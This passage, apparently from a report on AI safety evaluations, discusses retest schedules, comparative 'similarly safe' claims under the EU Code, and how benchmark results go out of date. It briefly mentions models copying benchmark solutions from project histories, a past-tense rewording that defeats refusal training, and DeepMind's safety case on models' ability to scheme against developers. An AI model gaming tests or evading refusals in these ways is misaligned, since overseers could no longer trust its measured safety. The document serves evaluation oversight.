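| 15-fold (5 × 3) | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 3.9-fold |
| 30-fold (5 × 6) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 5.5-fold |
| 81-fold (doubled progress) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.0-fold |

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a fourfold trigger and a six-month limit require new tests at about the same time. If it grows faster, the trigger requires them sooner. At the rate in the last row, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, but a fourfold trigger would require new tests in less than four months. Outsiders can check a time limit more easily, but only a compute trigger adjusts to the pace of development.

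The interval between tests also has to be short enough for the safety margin to last until the next one. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a model should pass with enough room to stay below the danger level even after a sixfold scale-up. If the buffer refers to effective compute, it would last 7.9 months at 15-fold annual growth, longer than a six-month interval. At 30-fold growth it would outlast the interval by about ten days, and at 81-fold it would run out more than a month before the next test.

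In practice, the buffer was never that dependable. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that its tests in one risk area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, which it considered acceptable while abilities were improving smoothly with scale. An assessor who reads that a model "passed with a margin" should ask how the developer estimated how much growth the margin would cover.

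Real models also improve in jumps rather than smoothly. A developer may spend months on one large training run and then release a model with several times the effective compute of the last one. The table is therefore better for judging whether an interval is reasonable than for predicting when a given model will need tests.

### How developers score on evaluation frequency

In the study by Stelling and colleagues, SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, used 65 criteria, one of which covers evaluation frequency. For full marks, a framework must describe a process for regularly repeating evaluations with the strongest available elicitation, so that the results reflect methods discovered since the last round. The schedule must depend on both time (every six months, for example) and growth in effective compute, and the company must clearly explain why it chose that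 frequency.

The scores varied enormously. METR, in its comparison of the same twelve companies, recorded only whether each policy addressed the timing or frequency of evaluations at all, and the two sets of findings look quite different side by side:

| Score from Stelling and colleagues | Developers | Does METR list evaluation frequency as present? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes |
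| 90% | Naver | Yes |
| 75% | Microsoft | Yes |
| 50% | G42, Magic | Yes |
| 10% | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| 0% | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon | Yes |
| 0% | xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere | No |

METR and SaferAI disagree about OpenAI, Meta and Amazon because they used different criteria. METR counts a policy as addressing the timing of tests if it promises tests before release. SaferAI gives no credit unless the company also says when it will test again. SaferAI's criterion is more useful to someone worried about stale evidence, and the median score on it was 5%.

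Some of the best answers came from companies outside the leading developers. Naver, a South Korean technology company, promises evaluations every three months or when performance rises sixfold. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate at least every six months. It says it does this to measure progress in fine-tuning and tools, which a compute trigger doesn't detect. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

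The frequency criterion makes up only 1.25% of a company's overall score, because it is 25% of its group, the group is 40% of a larger section on monitoring, that section is half of "risk treatment", and risk treatment is a quarter of the total. If OpenAI went from zero to full marks on frequency, its overall score would rise only from 33% to about 34%, roughly level with Anthropic's. The score on this criterion is therefore more useful than the overall ranking to a reader interested in outdated evidence.

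Anthropic's full marks are out of date. SaferAI scored version 2.2, which version 3 had replaced before the study came out. Version 3.4 would probably lose marks under the same rubric, because it schedules regular reports but has no compute trigger and no stated schedule for repeating the tests.

The study has other limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored what companies had written, so a company that retests every week without promising to do so would get zero. A company can also break a promise that earned it marks. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which is relevant to G42's scores, though G42's 50% here is not suspiciously high.

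### Who decides that an update is small

Strict schedules can make tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and it says the extra time let its teams improve their elicitation and get better results. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The concern is reasonable, since a hurried evaluation can miss a dangerous ability and still produce a reassuring score. But finishing three days late once is weak evidence for adding three months. Anthropic could have kept the interval and started work earlier, or allowed a short grace period.

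Light testing of small updates also saves a lot of work. Suppose a developer makes 12 updates a year, a full round of tests takes 20 working days, and a short screening test takes one. Full tests for every update would take 240 days. Now suppose only 2 of the 12 updates affect safety and the screening test catches 80% of such updates. Screening every update would take 12 days, full tests of the flagged updates would take 32 days on average, and two scheduled full rounds would take 40, for a total of 84 days, leaving aside false alarms. The developer would miss an update that affects safety about once every two and a half years, and the next scheduled round could catch it within six months. These figures are invented, but a developer could replace them with its own.

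OpenAI skipped most tests for the Pro setting of GPT-5 and published its reasoning, so outsiders could follow it.

The company that wants to release an update usually also decides whether the update is small. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company determines whether a model is significantly more capable, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside organisation reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must get external review of a Risk Report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed a very high threshold for automating AI research, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the new reports as a gain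 in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

The judgement is difficult even for an honest company. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like. Deciding whether one model is "significantly" more capable than another must be at least as subjective. An engineer who has spent three months on an update with an announced launch date is poorly placed to decide this.

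None of this shows that a developer has knowingly passed off a large change as a small one. Anthropic also gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. These internal checks make a plainly dishonest classification risky, but they help less against an honest mistake that everyone in the company shares.

On balance, light testing is defensible for most updates, provided that the developer uses test results, not its own impression, to decide which updates are small. METR's template works roughly this way, since its light tests can reveal a material change and so lead to a full assessment. The developer needs to set the limits before seeing the results. The bank in the earlier example might decide to run any new prompt through 2,000 standard conversations, and to do a full evaluation if refusals of improper requests fall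 by more than two percentage points.

The screening test should include some questions unrelated to the purpose of the change, because general benchmarks can miss side effects like those of the warmth training. Even a broad screening test will miss some problems, so the developer also needs a fixed date for the next full evaluation, regardless of the screening results.

An assessor can ask for the record of these decisions: what changed, who judged the change to be small, which tests the developer ran or skipped, what limits it had set beforehand, and which fully tested version it used for comparison. A developer that has screened its updates will have most of this on file. If the developer has only a statement that the update was minor, the assessor should treat the earlier results as outdated for every risk that the change could affect.

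## Relying on tests of an earlier or similar model

A developer launching a new model may have full test results for its predecessor but only a few for the new one. It can still argue for release by claiming that the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already accepted. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call this a *comparative argument*. It supports a "marginal safety claim" that system X is at least as safe as system Y, regardless of how safe Y is. OpenAI relied on a narrow form of this argument when it applied a checkpoint's results to the released o1.

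The argument needs three premises:

- Someone properly assessed the old model and found its risk acceptable.
- The comparison would have revealed any difference between the models that matters for safety.
- The new model brings no new way of causing harm.

Developers often leave unstated the premise that the old model was safe. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies related to AI safety cases and found that authors frequently claimed a system was "no worse than" a baseline without saying whether anyone had established that the baseline was safe. One of their own example arguments has this weakness. The argument is that a new model is acceptable because its safety scores match those of widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but a model can be widely used without having passed a safety assessment.

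The other premises can fail even when the old model's assessment was excellent. Two models may both score 98% on an easy test but differ greatly on hard tasks. Or they may have equal abilities, but only the new one is set up to send emails.

A claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one can be true even if total harm rises. If both models cause serious harm in the same share of conversations, but the new one has ten times as many conversations, it will cause about ten times as much harm. Anyone making the claim therefore needs to state whether they mean harm per conversation or total harm.

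### What Appendix 2 of the EU Code requires

Appendix 2 of the EU Code, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, lets a developer skip some of its usual duties for a new model if it judges the model "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer judges each risk separately, so a model may qualify on chemical and biological weapons but not on hacking. It compares a single version of each model.

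For a model to serve as the reference, all of these must be true:

- It went on the market before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report (the developer's account of the model's risks and safeguards).
- The developer has enough insight into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
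- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions, which concern scenarios, scores and known differences.

*Scenarios.* The developer looks for ways the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model meets this condition only if the developer can't reasonably foresee any that differ materially from those for the reference model. A model that can order laboratory supplies would probably fail this condition for biological weapons if the reference model could only give advice.

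The developer runs light benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities. Every score must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", although the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art and meet the Code's ordinary standards for evaluations.

The developer must not know of any difference between the two models' capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing risk. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

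The condition on scores covers only abilities. The condition on known differences covers propensities and safeguards, but a developer that has not compared these may not know of any differences. The models that researchers trained to sound warmer could have passed for this reason. Appendix 2 does not expressly excuse the developer from running its own evaluations, which should catch some such changes, but an assessor should still ask for side-by-side results on propensities and safeguards. METR's template framework adds differences in architecture and deployment to the list, which makes it harder to overlook a new tool or a much larger group of users.

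The developer also has to leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model, but the Code gives no figure for it. The Code applies this margin to the scores, the known differences and the developer's insight into the reference model, but not to the search for new scenarios, where a mistake may be hardest to measure.

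This safety margin is in tension with the "negligible margin of error" in the scores condition. The margin of error lets a new model pass with a slightly higher score, while the safety margin should make passing harder when the measurement is uncertain. A developer can satisfy both by setting a small limit on the score increase and requiring the highest plausible increase, not just the measured one, to stay below it.

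### The duties that fall away

If the new model qualifies, the developer no longer has to:

- have independent outside evaluators test it for that risk before release;
- give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards;
- send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, which otherwise applies to its most capable models on the market (for this exemption, the model must qualify on every risk the developer has identified);
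- publish a summary of the Model Report, where it would otherwise need to.

All four duties let people outside the company check its work. The AI Office can still check it, because the developer must justify in its Model Report how both models meet the criteria. But independent testers, who are well placed to notice that two models are less alike than the developer believes, may never get access to the new one. Members of the public may not learn that the developer used the rule.

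If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. That is reasonable if the problem is a gap in the developer's knowledge of the reference, but far too long if someone discovers that the reference helps people build weapons, since the new model probably does too. In that case, other parts of the Code should apply sooner. The developer may keep a model on the market only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must update the Model Report within a reasonable time once its justification has been materially undermined.

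### References from before the Code

The exception for older models was needed because no model could have completed the Code's assessment on the day the Code came out, so developers would otherwise have had no reference models. But it also lets developers rely on an older model without showing that anyone properly assessed it.

In a statement that Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three therefore meet the assessment requirement automatically. But in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Campos (2025) said that Google had released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, and that it was unclear whether the company had run its evaluations first.

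The "no other reasonable grounds" condition fills only part of this gap. It rules out an old model if an incident, a successful attack or a later test suggests that its risks are unacceptable, but it does not require anyone to look for such evidence. If nobody tested the model for manipulation, for example, the developer may have no grounds for concern simply because it has no results.

The missing assessment itself probably doesn't count as reasonable grounds, because that would exclude nearly every older model and leave the exception without a purpose. Weak testing is also a reason to doubt that a model is safe, which is different from a reason to believe that it is dangerous.

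A year of heavy use of the old model would probably expose common faults, but it reveals much less about rare attempts to build a weapon, which the developer might never detect. An assessor should therefore ask for the old model's results on the risk in question. If there are none, the comparison shows at most that the new model is about as dangerous as the old one, whose danger nobody has measured.

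The exception should matter less over time, because new leading models will generally score too far above those of mid-2025 to qualify. The exception will mostly help smaller and cheaper models.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model that scores 40% on a hacking test. The developer considers a score of 55% dangerous, and passes a new release if it scores no more than 3 points above the model it is compared with. The developer then makes eight releases, each scoring 2 points above the last. Every release passes when compared with its predecessor, but the eighth scores 56%, which is 16 points above the original and over the danger level.

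As with a compute trigger, the remedy is to measure from the last *fully assessed* model:

| Release | Score | Rise over predecessor | Rise over last fully assessed model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | – | – | Fully assessed |
| 1 | 42% | 2 | 2 | Passes the comparison |
| 2 | 44% | 2 | 4 | Needs a full assessment |
| 3 | 46% | 2 | 2 | Passes the comparison |
| 4 | 48% | 2 | 4 | Needs a full assessment |
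| 5 | 50% | 2 | 2 | Passes the comparison |
| 6 | 52% | 2 | 4 | Needs a full assessment |
| 7 | 54% | 2 | 2 | Passes the comparison |
| 8 | 56% | 2 | 4 | Needs a full assessment |

Half the releases still avoid a full assessment, but the eighth gets one, and the developer learns that it has crossed the danger level.

Appendix 2.1 probably requires this kind of comparison, although it does not explicitly state that a "similarly safe" model cannot become a reference. A reference must have undergone the full risk assessment unless it predates the Code. Under Appendix 2.2, if a similarly safe model loses its reference, the developer's duties include completing the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. A model with parts still to complete has not undergone the full assessment, so it cannot be a reference.

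A developer could argue instead that a model released under this exemption has met all the assessment's requirements, because the Code requires outside evaluators unless a model is similarly safe. But then it could keep releasing models indefinitely without an outside evaluator testing any of them. The Code's commitments are meant to be interpreted in light of their objective, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and this favours the stricter reading. The AI Office could settle the question with brief guidance.

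### Designing the comparison

Evaluators should retest the old model alongside the new one instead of relying on the old model's published score, which may be too low because elicitation methods improve over time. Both models should get the same questions and computing budget, but evaluators should adapt the prompts and tools to each, since a prompt that suits the old model may understate the new one's abilities. They should compare abilities using the versions with the fewest safeguards, and compare safeguards using the versions that customers get. If the retest shows that the old model is more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer may have to find a different reference model.

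The questions also have to be hard enough to separate the two models, but not so hard that both fail. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, count an evaluation as sensitive if it can detect meaningful changes in performance. They discuss three tests of whether models can find and exploit software flaws:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
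- BountyBench is more realistic and has a wider range of tasks, which helps to avoid scores near zero or near the maximum.
- CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws, and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a test that takes few resources and moving to a harder one if the results are inconclusive, are saturated (close to the maximum) or suggest higher risk. HonestCyberEval may be enough to compare two models if both fail most of it. If both do well, their equal scores do not show that they are equally dangerous, and evaluators need a harder test.

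The developer should set the largest acceptable rise in score before anyone sees the results, and this limit must be smaller than the gap between the fully assessed model's score and the danger level. In the example above, a fully assessed model at 54% would be just below the danger level, but a 3-point limit would let its successor reach 57%, which is above it.

The number of questions depends on how small a rise the evaluators need to rule out. Suppose they need to rule out a rise of 3 percentage points, each model answers about 40% of the questions correctly, and exactly one of the two models is correct on 10% of the questions. The evaluators want at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is 3 points better, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally capable. The standard formula gives (1.645 + 0.842)<sup>2</sup> × 0.10 / 0.03<sup>2</sup>, or about 690 questions, where 1.645 and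 0.842 are the normal distribution values for 5% and 80%. If the evaluators used different questions for each model, the 0.10 would become 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and they would need about 3,300 questions per model.

This test requires the developer to show that any rise is below the limit. Statisticians call it a non-inferiority test, and Lee and colleagues list it among the methods for marginal safety claims. Reporting that a test "found no significant difference" is much weaker, because a developer could pass more easily by testing less. With 100 questions and the same rate of disagreement, an ordinary significance test would miss a real rise of 5 points about half the time.

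A model that is really 2 points better would pass the 690-question test only about one time in five, so most of the small steps in the example would have led to a full assessment. The evaluators would need roughly 6,200 questions to give such a model an 80% chance of passing. They would still need a fixed reference even with a good test, because a developer with a large enough test, or small enough steps, could pass every time.

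The Code requires every score to be no higher than the reference model's. Even an identical model would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting this requirement on ten independent benchmarks, ignoring ties, so developers need some allowance for error. If each benchmark used the 690-question design, an equally capable model would pass all ten about 11% of the time. Increasing each benchmark to about 1,500 questions would bring this back to 80%.

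### The case for the rule

Campos defends the rule with the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, with Opus the most capable. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them and can put most of its effort into Opus.

The rule could save a lot of evaluation work. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, and it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If outside evaluators tested each model for each risk separately, they would need to do twelve evaluations of about that length. Under the rule, they could do four, all on Opus. Qualified evaluators can be hard to find, and the Code has an exception for developers that search for one and fail.

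The rule also fits the EU's principle of proportionality, which binds regulators. Mougan and colleagues explain that a regulator should not demand a burdensome evaluation if a lighter one would be equally effective. This becomes more pressing as the number of models grows. The experts who led the drafting of the Code expected its duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years.

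This defence is convincing for a weaker model that is released alongside a fully assessed one. The developer still has to check the weaker model's safeguards, since the same measure can work differently on different models, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did. It should also consider that a cheaper model may attract many more users.

The defence is less convincing when a successor scores slightly higher than its reference model and passes because the developer considers the increase minor. The rule then exempts the model from outside testing just as its abilities are growing. A developer that relies on the allowance for minor increases should still ask an outside evaluator to run the comparison, which would take much less time than a full assessment.

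## How results age when the model stays the same

Test results can stop supporting a safety claim even when the model hasn't changed. Attackers may have found new ways to attack it, or different people may have started using it. Researchers may also discover that the test was faulty from the start. Nobody could act on that fault until it was found, so an assessor has to treat the discovery as a change in the evidence, even though the result was never sound.

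### What can change around a model

Capability scores can rise as evaluators' prompts and tools improve, even while the weights stay the same. In a small test reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR ran five models on the same tasks with its own older testing software and with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the older software, which METR attributes to slightly stronger elicitation. An assessor therefore can't assume that a newer test set-up gets more out of a model.

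Refusal results depend on which attacks the red team knew. Earlier refusal tests, for example, had never tried rewording requests in the past tense, and this defeated safety training without any change to the models. Results on safeguards probably age faster than most others, because attackers keep looking for new methods and need only one that works.

A change in users can raise the rate of harm without any new attack. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations with adults and 2% of conversations with teenagers. The overall rate is about 0.2% if teenagers account for 5% of conversations in the test, and it rises to about 0.9% if they later account for 40%. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) argues that people also change their behaviour in response to a system. For example, customers learn to game a chatbot, and insurance underwriters who rely on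 a recommendation engine lose the independent judgement that evaluators once compared the engine with. This is plausible, but the paper contains no measurements of it.

Test results can also go out of date because facts change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal question answering, describes earlier research in which eight leading models did much worse on medical questions that required up-to-date answers. A model that gave correct advice when a hospital tested it may therefore give wrong advice after medical guidelines change. The test's answer key can become outdated too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that old benchmarks marked some correct answers wrong because the facts had changed since someone wrote the key. Its measure of these errors exceeded 10% in more than half of cases.

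Finally, people learn about new kinds of harm. After OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for flattering its users, assessors had a reason to look for flattery tests in the results of older chatbots. If a chatbot had not been tested for flattery, its scores stayed the same but now supported a narrower claim about its safety. Nobody can estimate how often people will make such discoveries.

### How METR's estimate for one model moved

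METR's main measure of what AI agents can do is the *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. It describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

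METR has a model attempt every task several times, then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In December 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026 it revised its set of tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The new set had 228 tasks, and 31 of them would take a human at least eight hours, up from 14. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

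| Model | Horizon on the first task set | Horizon on the second task set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |

On March 3, METR corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty on steep curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon would fall from 320 minutes to 256, which is below the original estimate.

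Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 300 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 would have been under the limit in December, over it in January and possibly under it again in March, even though the model had not changed.

METR's original announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, reported this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January interval was narrower, from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, and all three figures fall inside both intervals. An assessor who had used the interval instead of the single figure would have had little to revise. The large fall for GPT-4 is harder to attribute to this uncertainty, because the new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the earlier interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

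Even the new intervals leave out some uncertainty. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon *fell* to 9 hours. The model had originally failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures had made the curve flatter, so it extended further into longer tasks. When METR instead left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. An assessor whose decision depends on such a figure should ask how much it changes under other reasonable methods of analysis.

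METR could make these corrections because it had kept detailed data and could still run many of the models. Even so, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Other results are often harder to recheck. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. If one of those tests turns out to be faulty, it may be impossible to work out the correct score.

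### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports from open-source projects. A model reads a report and changes the code, and it solves the problem if the new code passes automated tests that the model cannot see. The benchmark matters for safety because OpenAI used programming ability to judge how dangerous a model might be if it acted alone. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously a key part of the "medium" risk level for model autonomy.

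To make SWE-bench Verified reliable, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and it kept 500. But in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one required a specific function name that was not in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

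OpenAI chose problems that o3 found hard, and faulty tests are one reason a problem is hard, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of all 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't choose may include more with faulty tests. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. This slowdown could have been caused by the faulty tests rather than by models reaching the limit of their programming ability.

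OpenAI also found that answers had leaked into training data. It used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce either the original fix or specific wording from at least some of the problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case by using knowledge of a later version of the software.

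These two faults push scores in opposite directions. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look weaker than it is, so they can hide a dangerous ability. Leaked answers make it look stronger, which may lead a developer to take unnecessary precautions. For a test of refusals, leaks are the more dangerous fault, because a model trained on the questions may refuse them but still answer similar ones. An assessor who learns of a fault should first work out whether it raises or lowers the score.

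The replacement for a faulty test can also be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for another benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that CAIS also adopted it for a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety. Later the same year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public set were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

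OpenAI pointed out that such flaws are becoming easier to find because AI models can now inspect thousands of tasks closely. This is good for future tests, but it will probably also show that many more old results are unreliable.

### The proposal that evidence decays

Srivastava and Sah propose treating this loss of value as a general property of evidence. They define confidence as a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the evidence supports a decision, such as keeping a system in use. An organisation sets a threshold in advance, with a higher one for decisions where mistakes would be worse. Its approval of the system lapses when confidence falls below the threshold. As an illustration, they use the formula for exponential decay:

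C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−λt</sup>

C<sub>0</sub> is the confidence immediately after the tests, t is the time since then, and λ is a decay rate particular to the system. Approval lasts for ln(C<sub>0</sub>/τ)/λ, where τ is the threshold. If confidence starts at 0.95, the formula gives these periods:

| Decay rate λ, per month | Approval lasts, threshold 0.80 | Approval lasts, threshold 0.90 |
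|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17 months | 5.4 months |
| 0.10 | 1.7 months | 16 days |

The numbers in the table are invented, because Srivastava and Sah do not estimate λ for any system. They recommend basing the interval between tests on a measured decay rate, and guess that approval might last years for a simple, stable classifier but only weeks for an AI agent in a changing market. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework against real decisions, that the exponential formula is only illustrative, and that real decay is often sudden.

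They also write that confidence should eventually fall to whatever it would be with no evidence, but the formula always takes it to zero. If confidence decayed towards a no-evidence level of 0.5 instead, with λ at 0.01 and a threshold of 0.80, approval would last 40 months rather than 17. An organisation that took its retest date from this formula would be relying on a curve that no data supports.

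*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar formula for certifying AI agents that take part in economic activity. The formula's exponential decay is fastest at the start. With λ at 0.10 per month, a score of 1.00 loses about 0.10 in the first month and 0.03 in the twelfth. The paper mistakenly defends the curve on the grounds that decay starts slowly and then accelerates. Its other proposal, random spot checks that become more likely over time, is better because it could catch a sudden change.

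The measured cases don't look much like smooth decay. METR's estimates changed on particular dates, when it revised its tasks or corrected its statistics, and they rose for some models and fell for others. Confidence in SWE-bench Verified should have dropped sharply when OpenAI published its audit. The threshold is the useful part of Srivastava and Sah's proposal. It lets an organisation demand fresher evidence for riskier decisions, and it doesn't depend on their formula.

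### A fixed date or a named event

Developers can tie re-evaluation to a date or an event, and the choice matters most when the model itself isn't changing. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, favours specifying events. Developers would state which changes invalidate a claim, which monitoring signals count as a warning and how much they must then retest.

Expiry by event saves work because developers retest only when they have a reason to. They can also limit the retest to the results that the event affects. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes this as part of a scheme for keeping records of evidence, but nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice. Expiry by event works only if someone notices the event. A developer knows when it changes its own model, but it may not hear about a new attack that strangers discuss online or a fault that another company finds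 in a benchmark. It also has a commercial reason not to look very hard for such events. A gradual change in users may never produce a distinct event at all.

A fixed date for retesting works even when nobody is watching for changes, which helps explain why some rules include one. But the choice of date is somewhat arbitrary. If a new attack appears the day after a six-monthly test, the old result stays in force for almost six more months. If nothing relevant has changed, the developer may repeat expensive work for little benefit. *Version Drift*, an essay on how evaluations go out of date, warns that arbitrary monthly retests can become paperwork.

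Combining scheduled reviews with retesting after relevant events is better than using either alone. If something invalidates a result at a random moment and the developer reviews its results every six months, the invalid result stays in use for three months on average. If the developer also watches for such events, notices 80% of them and retests within two weeks, the average falls to about one month. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a model from aviation. Under DO-330, a standard for software tools, a qualification lapses after relevant changes unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. The paper recommends that AI governance documents state the events that end their validity, a maximum interval and who is responsible for starting the review.

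The developer should also have to justify the length of the interval. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. It recommends that reviewers ask how long such an argument stays valid and why, and that the argument include an explanation of what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

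When the date arrives and the model has not changed, repeating the old test is mostly a waste of time, because the result should be about the same. The developer needs to try current attacks, sample current users and check whether anyone has found faults in the test. *Version Drift* suggests keeping a fixed set of questions to detect changes in the system's behaviour, and another that is updated to cover new risks and failures that have come up in use.

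The date on a report can be a poor guide to whether its results still hold. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI and found that the newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days when the study appeared. Three of the studies were preprints that went online on the same day in July 2026, when their newest models were already 455 to 722 days old. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so the figures don't describe the field as a whole. Despite the title, Iacono doesn't estimate a general rate of decay, and argues that a ranking of current models can go out of date with the next release, while a finding about how far students trust AI may last much longer.

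An insurer's year-old test can be better evidence than a shop's test from last week if less has changed since the insurer's test. The insurer uses a model to copy policy numbers from its own printed forms, and ordinary software checks every number against a database. It tested the system on 10,000 forms. The model, the prompt, the forms and the staff who scan them are still the same, and nobody has found a fault in the test. The shop tested a shopping assistant that searches the live web, and it adds products and edits the assistant's instructions every day. But if the insurer starts accepting photographs of forms from customers, who could write hidden instructions to the model on them, it will need a new test that day.

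## Finding the risk areas the tests left out

Retesting keeps old results current, but it cannot reveal a risk that nobody thought to test for. To find such risks, an assessor can make a coverage table with a row for each way the system could cause harm and a column for each condition of use that could affect the result. The assessor then marks each cell *tested*, *tested by proxy* or *untested*.

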